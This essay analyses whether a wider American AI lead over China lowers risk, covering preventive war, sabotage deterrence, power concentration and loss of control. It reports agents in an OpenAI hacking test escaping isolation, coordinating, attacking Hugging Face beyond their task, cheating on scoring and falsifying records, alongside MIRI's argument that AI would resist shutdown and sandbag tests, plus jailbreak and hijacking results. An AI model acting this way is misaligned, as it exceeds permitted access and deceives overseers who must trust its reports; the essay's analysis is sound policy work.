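In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. Because the United States considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control, it builds. The same reasoning could lead a government that is behind to take a much larger risk. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of being at a rival's mercy, it might build a system with a 50% chance of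 escaping control, provided that doing so would let it win.

A reaction of this kind could cancel the benefit of a wider lead. If the United States widened its lead from six months to 12 and China responded by working twice as fast, the United States could still pause for only six months before China caught up. It is uncertain whether China could double its speed while short of chips.

Stealing an AI model costs less than developing one, and Katzke and Futerman think a determined state could probably steal a leading model despite strict security, because people make mistakes, take bribes or change their minds about their work. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Isolating computers from outside networks and watching staff closely would make theft harder, but would be expensive and might drive away the best researchers.

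### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

The theory behind the second danger comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about who would win. Or they may agree about that but be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

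Preventive war comes from the second problem. Suppose two countries are competing over stakes worth 1.00 in total, and each would lose 0.20 by fighting, whoever wins. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war today but expects only a 5% chance once the leader finishes its new weapon.

- If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.
- If it waits, it can expect a share of about 0.05, in line with its strength by then.

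The follower does better by fighting now. If it waits, it may not get even 0.05, because fighting later would be worth 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 to it. Its threat to fight would no longer be believable, so the leader would not have to offer it anything.

The leader also gets only 0.30 from a war today, so both countries would be better off with any split that gave each of them more than 0.30. The leader could, for example, promise the follower 0.35 forever and keep 0.65. But once the leader has its weapon, it has no reason to keep giving 0.35 to a country that could barely defend itself. The follower knows this, so it doesn't accept the promise.

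Fearon's own model has many rounds. A rising state, with a chance *p*₁ of winning a war now and *p*₂ from the next round onwards, makes a demand in each round, and the declining state can accept or fight. If *c* is the declining state's cost of war and *δ* is the weight that both sides give to the next round compared with this one, the declining state attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The condition applies as long as a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. For governments that care about the distant future, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is tiny. Even if the rising state offered everything at stake in the present round, it could not compensate the declining state for what it would lose in later rounds.

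A follower can reason this way without expecting anyone to invade it. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise of restraint would have been of little use, because nobody could have enforced it. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

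Superintelligence could be an extreme case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, points out that countries that break treaties usually lose trade and allies, but nobody could impose such losses on a country with a decisive advantage. The essay gives a country that built superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. A rival might be happy to let another country build it if the benefits were sure to be shared, so the essay considers ways to make a promise to share them believable. Reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant what they signed, and developers could train the AI to refuse to help its own country overpower others. Neither method is ready for a government to stake its survival on.

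Fearon mentions that a rising state can also give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Under the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. The equivalent today might be for the US to give up a wide lead by letting China buy enough chips to stay close, which export controls are meant to prevent.

Secrecy also creates the first of Fearon's two problems. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not what is running in them or how good its unreleased models are. A follower might attack because it overestimates the lead. More openness would probably help, although, according to the essay, a country could also become more frightened as it learned more.

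### Where an attack might fall

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Governments might launch such attacks because they fear a rival's advantage, or fear that the rival will lose control of its own system.

Taiwan is an especially tempting target because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building human-level AI with chips made there, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Export controls could add to the temptation, since the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops. But an attack on Taiwan would do little about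 the chips already in American data centres, so it would make more sense as a way to limit American AI growth over several years than to stop a project weeks from completion.

Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the fighting limited, destroying enough equipment to remove the American lead in the belief that the United States would not start a nuclear war over data centres. Chinese strategists already attach great importance to mutual vulnerability, in which each nuclear power remains able to hurt the other, and superintelligence could end it. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first does not rule out conventional or cyber attacks. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. This is fairly weak evidence about real governments, because players do not have to live with the consequences.

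Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone would attack. They think politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like a software project. Cyberattacks might not stop the work. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

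### Sabotage as a deterrent

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state would know this, none should try.

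MAIM would limit the useful size of a lead. The United States could stay ahead in ordinary AI, but rivals would not let it convert its lead into a monopoly. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and making clear which projects would provoke a response.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act in advance, against research its rival is trying to hide. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that this approach depends on there being a level of progress that outsiders can detect while they can still prevent superintelligence.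 If they act too early, they risk a war over a project that might have failed anyway, and if they wait too long, the superintelligence will already exist.

Even successful sabotage could achieve little, because a country with about nine times its rival's compute could move the work to another site. If the leader's models are also better at finding and repairing security flaws, the follower has to break into systems that a stronger AI defends. So although a wider lead would make the follower more desperate to sabotage the leader, it would probably also make the sabotage less effective.

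Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the problem would arise in this form, because the two countries are only months apart and neither may ever gain a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a lead of a few months could grow quickly through recursive self-improvement, and that no state would then rely on a rival's good intentions. Russia, for instance, would not trust an American assurance that its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. The reply gives good reasons for rivals to want to interfere, but it does not show that they would know when to do so.

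### A leader without a rival

A wide lead could be dangerous even if it never provoked anyone. The leading country would have little to fear from others, and its leaders might use that freedom badly. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and create an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Many Americans would welcome this, but the governments in Beijing and Moscow would have to trust every future American president not to abuse that superiority.

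Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger exists inside the leading country too, because a system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Those people could be the heads of a company, the director of a government project or members of the national security establishment. A coup would be far more likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the American constitution, but Katzke and Futerman point out that its checks and balances rest on the assumption that nobody has overwhelming power. They would want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. Building such a system is a problem of law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and a rushed, secret project is unlikely to solve it.

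The width of the lead matters a great deal to how freely the United States could use its power abroad, because a rival that can retaliate is the main limit on what a powerful country can do. It matters less to the risk of a takeover at home. A strong China would not protect Americans from their own government, and a close race might even help a small group take control by giving them a reason for secrecy and emergency powers. A comfortable lead would at least leave time for public debate. The fear of a domestic takeover is therefore a better argument against building superintelligence in secret than against being far ahead.

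Dominance may also be harder to achieve than its supporters and critics assume. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. He suspects that even a very large technological advantage would not let one country impose its values on another without causing more harm than it would find morally acceptable. A leading country with fewer scruples would have more options.

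### Why the case for racing undermines itself

*The Manhattan Trap* combines the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power in one argument against racing. Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs that lead people to recommend a race and ask what else those beliefs imply, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming or what it would do.

The first belief is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in military capability, since a gradual rise would let other countries keep up or interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second belief is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. If China did not understand this, it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no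 Chinese project to beat.

Put together, these beliefs mean that China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which the United States could go ahead without a serious risk of attack:

1. China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then there was no race to win.
2. The United States hides how close it is. This is unlikely to work, because such a project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
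3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to keep racing. But then the race is very close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

A lead wide enough to allow a long pause would also be wide enough to convince China that it was going to lose, which challenges the argument that a lead buys time. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China can erase the lead if it can steal American work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

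The danger would remain even if the United States won the race. If an AI system that could defeat every army escaped control, nobody could stop it. A sudden jump in capability would also leave little time to develop methods of controlling such a system. Even if the United States kept control, its own democracy would still be under threat.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, the two countries each get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other side will hold back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

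The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which implies that a country that raced alone and won would be hardly better off than if both had raced. Someone who thought superintelligence was controllable and winning very valuable might put the payoff at 12, and then racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman base the low figure on the dangers they have just described, but a government that discounts those dangers would assign different payoffs.

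Their argument is also narrower than a case against any large lead. They say explicitly that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A country might be two years ahead in ordinary AI and use the time for safety research. It is less clear whether China would notice the difference, or believe it, because the same data centres would serve both ordinary AI and a race to superintelligence.

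### What would hold a follower back

Most replies to the preventive-war argument amount to changing one of the numbers in the earlier example. The table changes them one at a time. It assumes that the follower keeps a 0.50 share if the lead is not decisive, and that the winner of a decisive race gets 0.95.

| Change to the example | Attack now | Wait | Better for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.05 | Attack |
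| War costs the follower 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.05 | Wait |
| An attack has a 20% chance of success | 0.00 | 0.05 | Wait |
| The lead has a 30% chance of becoming decisive | 0.30 | 0.37 | Wait |
| The follower has a 40% chance of winning the race | 0.30 | 0.41 | Wait |
| The leader can guarantee a share of 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Wait |

Any one of these changes is enough to prevent war, and several of them seem realistic. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed 60% of what either side hoped to gain. With the other numbers unchanged, China attacks only if it thinks the American lead has more than a 44% chance of becoming decisive. Many experts would give a lower figure. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

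The replies are weaker against covert sabotage. China might suffer very little from a cyberattack it could deny, so an attempt could be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success. For this reason, sabotage seems much more likely than invasion, although one could lead to the other.

A very wide lead might discourage racing altogether. A follower with no chance of catching up gains nothing by cutting corners, and it might prefer to reach an agreement with the leader. Aschenbrenner hoped for something like this when he proposed that Washington negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to reach that position without provoking a war, and then either intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Katzke and Futerman add that if one country builds its lead slowly, the others can foresee the result and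 have plenty of time to act.

A narrow gap is also dangerous, because either side might strike first. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose each side would win 75% of the time if it struck first and 25% if the other did, with war again costing each side 0.20. Striking first would be worth 0.55 to either side. Peace would have to give each at least 0.55 to remove the temptation, but there is only 1.00 to divide. Mateusz thinks even the likely winner of an AI race might attack, just to bring its chance of losing closer to zero. However, Fearon finds that leaders rarely reason this way, and did not even in July 1914, when they thought the advantages of striking first were large. He considers preventive fears more common and more important.

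A medium-sized gap could be the most dangerous. A follower that is very close may still hope to win, and one that is very far behind may be unable to do much damage. A follower in between can see that it is losing but can still hurt the leader. If so, moving from today's lead to an overwhelming one would take the United States through the range in which China has the most reason to attack.

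## The case that loss of control does not depend on which country leads

People who see loss of control as the main danger often reason from the technology instead of from how governments and companies would behave. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet reliably align AI systems much smarter than people.
2. A system of this kind that escaped control would harm everyone, including its builders.
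3. So for this risk, the builder's nationality makes no difference.

The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that every builder is about equally likely to lose control. The two existing premises show only that the harm would be equally bad whoever caused it. A builder who took more care, or had more time, might be less likely to lose control.

### Why MIRI expects every builder to fail

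The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that anyone who built superintelligence with today's methods would almost certainly lose control of it. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by MIRI's leaders, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

The argument starts with how developers make AI. They run a training process that automatically adjusts a model until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Afterwards, they cannot explain why it makes a particular choice. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served its purpose until people invented junk food. A goal that an AI system picked up in training might likewise match its developers' wishes only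 until the system became capable enough to pursue it in new ways.

A capable system with the wrong goal would also be hard to correct. MIRI argues that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks must be good at getting around obstacles, and that being shut down or given a new goal is an obstacle to almost any task. More resources and more control also help with almost any task, so pursuing them would bring the system into conflict with people. MIRI does not assume that AI has emotions or an instinct to survive.

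Testing would not show whether an AI system would try to take over, because a system with no chance of succeeding may behave well for that reason alone. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game. The first real test would come when the system could seize control, and people might not survive a failure. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve the problem in time, because its managers would struggle to tell which experts had a workable plan.

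MIRI calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb" and expects the same result whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that if the United States built superintelligence first and used it to dominate every other country, its dominance would not last, because power would sooner or later pass to the models themselves. MIRI also thinks the United States would struggle to measure its own lead, since a model might deliberately do badly on tests. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty extends the warning to anyone who builds such a system anywhere, which is why the institute wants an international halt.

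MIRI is more convincing about how alignment could fail than about how likely failure is. It quotes several people who take the danger seriously but are less certain than MIRI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once called 10% a reasonable number for the chance of extinction within 20 years, and another time put the risk above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%. Anyone who accepts a figure in the middle has to allow that a careful builder might succeed where a careless one would fail.

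### How much the builder could matter

The strong version of this case is that the leader's identity is irrelevant to loss of control. A weaker version is that nationality matters less than how fast and how carefully the builder works. The strong version would be nearly right if a careful builder had a 94% chance of losing control and a careless one had a 98% chance, but badly wrong if the chances were 10% and 50%. In the second case, nationality would matter to the extent that one country's developers were more careful than the other's.

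There are political reasons to expect some care from both countries. American companies face courts, reporters, and employees who can resign and speak out. China's ruling party wants to keep its monopoly on power, so it has reason to fear an AI system it cannot control, and it can order a company to stop. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to China's AI regulator, has proposed emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments and no longer deploying models. But officials in an authoritarian system may hide bad news from their superiors, and then the order to stop would come too late.

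Even a careful leader would not remove the danger posed by the country in second place. Suppose an American company builds a safe superintelligence in January and a careless Chinese company builds an unsafe one in July. The American lead would have delayed the danger by six months. MIRI similarly argues that cautious projects that halt voluntarily do nothing to stop reckless ones.

The six months would be valuable if the United States used them to strengthen its defences, persuade China to wait, or share the methods that had made its own system safe. Sharing those methods might do more good than a longer lead, provided Chinese developers trusted them and the methods did not also make Chinese AI more powerful.

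### Whether American developers take more care

The best-known evidence that US laboratories take more care than Chinese ones is from 2025. Three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for US models.

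The jailbreak figures come from a larger study that NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the best American models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

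Hijacking and jailbreaking are both forms of misuse by outsiders, so neither test provides much evidence about loss of control. The 8% figure also depends on the attack that CAISI chose. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system examined.

CAISI belongs to a government department whose head presented the results as proof that American AI dominates, but Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, found something similar when it compared models from 15 developers in 2025. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 against 31 kinds of jailbreak, so the result favours those two American companies rather than American companies in general.

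Newer tests show that the best Chinese models have improved. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. DeepSeek did badly on a different test, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the 94% figure is evidently a poor description of Chinese models today.

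GLM-5.2 still had serious weaknesses. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than leading American models did.

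There is less evidence on loss of control, and it looks worse. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia's earlier comparison used an honesty test as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% of all the models tested scored below 50.

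The count of three laboratories in 13 covers only what laboratories publish, and Chinese developers do some testing out of public view. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, examined 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has found high risks in its tests but publishes most results without naming the models. CAICT added frontier risks to its tests in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

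Chinese researchers have also begun to study loss of control directly. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier model risks in 2025, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) addresses out-of-control systems among other dangers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the framework a significant step but judged Chinese risk evaluation far less mature than that in the United States and Britain.

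The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. The table gives the grades of the American and Chinese companies. The "Existential safety" column is the most relevant to loss of control because it covers a company's plans, monitoring and research for preventing an AI catastrophe.

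| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | F | F |
| xAI | US | F | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | F |

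On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2.0, the five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. The gap between the best and worst American companies is 2.0 points, almost twice the gap between the two countries' averages. If xAI held the American lead, it would be hard to argue that the more careful country was ahead. The grades may also understate Chinese efforts, because they reward public disclosure and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey.

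Chinese practice has changed since the experts gave their grades. Concordia's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot was restricting the use of Kimi for hacking. These steps also mostly concern misuse.

The evidence supports the weaker claim, that it matters little which country leads, better than the strong claim that it doesn't matter at all. The most careful developers are American, which is some reason to prefer that they lead. But even they earned no more than a D+ for existential safety, so they are poorly prepared and the other developers are hardly prepared at all.

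### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest recent failure of control happened at one of the more highly graded companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran them with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers, where they should have had no access to the internet or to one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the trouble began with agents that kept trying after getting stuck on those 198 tasks.

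OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared system and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

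The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many had already found the correct answers by cheating but expected the scoring system to reject answers reached the wrong way, and OpenAI's version did not check how answers were reached. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably outside their task, then went ahead. Others looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it small-scale.

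Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack started on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July apparently did not know about the message board.

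METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered little more than the week of the attack, and had to use unreliable AI tools to read most of the material. But the main facts match OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

The incident supports the premise that developers cannot yet reliably align capable systems, but people stopped these agents and the damage was limited, so it does not show that a loss of control would harm everyone. OpenAI was not unusually careless by industry standards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies.

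A leading country is also likely to face such failures first, because its laboratories build the most capable systems. A wider American lead would make the first serious loss of control more likely to happen in the United States. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and their developers will then face the same problem.

OpenAI's response to the incident is a better argument for preferring an American leader. The company locked away the model that was mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs and gave outside investigators more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Other developers can learn from the investigators' findings. It is uncertain whether a Chinese company would have been as open, and CAICT's habit of omitting the names of the models it tests is a reason for doubt. But OpenAI disclosed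 its involvement only after Hugging Face had reported the break-in.

### When a longer lead would help

The size of the lead matters to loss of control only if alignment is neither too easy nor too hard. Suppose that making a dangerous system safe takes *T* months longer than building it, and that the leader spends its whole lead on the safety work. Widening the lead from six months to 18 then changes the outcome only if *T* is more than 6 but no more than 18. If *T* is smaller, the leader finishes in time with either lead, and if it is larger, the leader finishes in time with neither. In general, widening a lead raises the chance of finishing in time by the probability that *T* is greater than the shorter lead but no greater than the longer one.

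The probabilities in the next table are invented, purely to illustrate the calculation.

| Extra time that safety needs | Probability | Six-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Safe | Safe |
| Between 6 and 18 months | 30% | Unsafe | Safe |
| More than five years | 40% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Total chance of safety | | 30% | 60% |

On these numbers, widening the lead to 18 months doubles the chance of safety, and all of the gain comes from the middle row. Widening it further, to 30 months, would gain nothing unless partly finished safety work also lowered the risk, because the remaining cases need more than five years.

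People who disagree about the value of a lead may be disagreeing about these probabilities. Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk implies a substantial probability for the middle row. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers, which implies that nearly all the probability belongs in the bottom row. If someone with that view gave the middle row 2%, a wider lead would improve the chance of safety by only two percentage points. For an optimist who gave the top row 90%, the improvement would be at most ten points. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree that the size of the lead hardly matters for this risk, even though they disagree widely about how large the risk is.

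The 30-point gain is also a maximum, reached only if the leader spends every extra month on safety. If the chance of that were only one in three, the expected gain would fall to ten points. A wider lead would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally catastrophic war by more than ten points.

Who builds the AI can matter even when the length of the lead does not. In the top row, safe methods already exist, but a careless company might not use them. A lead of a few weeks would be enough to put a careful company first, and the main task would then be to get the careless one to adopt the same methods. In the bottom row, neither company knows a safe method, so MIRI's claim that nationality makes no difference is close to true.

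### Harms that depend on who leads

An AI system that nobody controlled would not enforce any government's ideology. If people keep control, the leading country's aims matter a great deal, because its government and companies decide what the most capable systems do.

Repression is the clearest example. Anthropic describes how the Chinese state uses AI to censor speech and how its security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. Anthropic also says that China's exports of this technology have helped other authoritarian governments suppress dissent.

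Political control also affects the models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the study of DeepSeek, the Chinese models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

An American lead does not guarantee protection against surveillance, although a company can refuse its government in public much more easily in the United States than in China. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

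The length of the lead matters less here than which country is ahead. The Chinese police do not need the world's best model to read messages or recognise faces, so even a two-year American lead would do little for people who already live under Chinese surveillance. The lead could do more in other countries by giving their governments a reason to choose American systems and the rules that come with them, though many might still prefer cheaper Chinese systems.

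## Whether limits are easier to negotiate when the gap is narrow or wide

A binding agreement to slow down, as in Ryan Greenblatt's Plan A, would give developers time for safety work without anyone having to be far ahead. So even people who doubt that the United States would use a lead well have reason to ask whether a wide lead makes an agreement with China more likely. Some think the two countries will sign one only if they are nearly even, while others think China will accept limits only once it is clearly losing.

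### Why near-equals might agree

DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025, and many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less.

In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start may as well run. Two runners who start level would do better to cancel the race, since neither can be confident of surviving. Likewise, when two countries' AI systems are about equally good, each government has to take seriously that it might lose. If it fears domination more than it wants to dominate, it should prefer a truce.

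A hypothetical example shows how agreement on a truce depends on the gap. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and each government values an even-handed truce at 0.7 because it prefers a safe draw to a coin toss. If the leader's probability of winning is *p*, the leader signs only when *p* is below 0.7, and the follower signs only when 1 − *p* is below 0.7. Both therefore sign when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. If *p* is 0.9, the follower would gladly sign, but the leader would refuse.

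A leader might accept a truce on better terms, such as one that froze the present gap. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib reject that solution, arguing that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The reason may be that nobody can enforce a stronger country's promises, as in Fearon's theory of war. A wide gap therefore makes any terms hard to agree on, because the leader dislikes an equal deal and the follower dislikes an unequal one.

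China might accept limits that did not keep it behind permanently. A deal could expire after a few years, or let China catch up slowly while both countries worked on safety. The United States would be giving up its lead to gain time, which it might think worthwhile if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared China.

Goldstein and Salib propose in their subtitle to "Trade Throttling for Pacing", where "trade" means "exchange". Throttling presumably means holding back Chinese AI development, most obviously by restricting chips. The United States would threaten to throttle China and would drop the threat if China agreed that both countries should slow down. Goldstein and Salib want an agreement that China can regard as fair, but they rely on American strength to get it. That strength is mainly the gap in compute, since the United States can cut off chips more easily than ideas. However,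 threatening to hold China back could itself provoke the racing or sabotage that an agreement is meant to prevent.

In their earlier article, Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line, so the rewards may grow faster than the lead. An AI system that is 5% better than a rival's might raise a country's chance of winning a war by 5%, while one that is 10% better might raise it by 20%. They describe such a race as having "momentum". The leading country has good reason to speed up, while countries that are level gain little from each improvement, especially if the other side matches it.

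Momentum helps explain why a leading country would refuse to stop, but it also weakens the case for a truce between equally matched countries. A country can match only the investments it knows about, and recursive self-improvement could turn a rival's small, secret head start into a decisive lead.

### What a leader can offer and how much cheating it can absorb

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, wants the United States and China to adopt strict safeguards together and perhaps regulate the pace of AI. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as power-seeking and thinks it would be much more likely to cooperate if American capabilities were comfortably ahead. Anthropic also thinks a strong American position helps negotiations. A country that is catching up quickly may prefer to wait because its bargaining position improves every month, while one that is falling further behind has more reason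 to settle. The leader can also offer or withhold chips, models and safety methods.

Smith does not explain why a party that cares so much about power would accept an agreement that confirmed its weakness. It might instead try to catch up before negotiating. His view is more persuasive for limits that also protect the follower, such as measures against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because China would want those even if it were far behind.

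In his essays on pacing, Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He has welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments agreed on in September. Keeping the controls protects the US lead during the talks but withholds the concession that China would probably value most. The United States could still offer to slow its own development, which should matter a good deal to a country that fears being left behind. Goldstein and Salib would go further and include the export controls in the bargain.

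It is uncertain how much China would concede in return for chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. Chinese developers may well want more H200s than their government wants them to have, but Beijing would do the negotiating, and a government set on self-sufficiency will give up less for second-best American chips.

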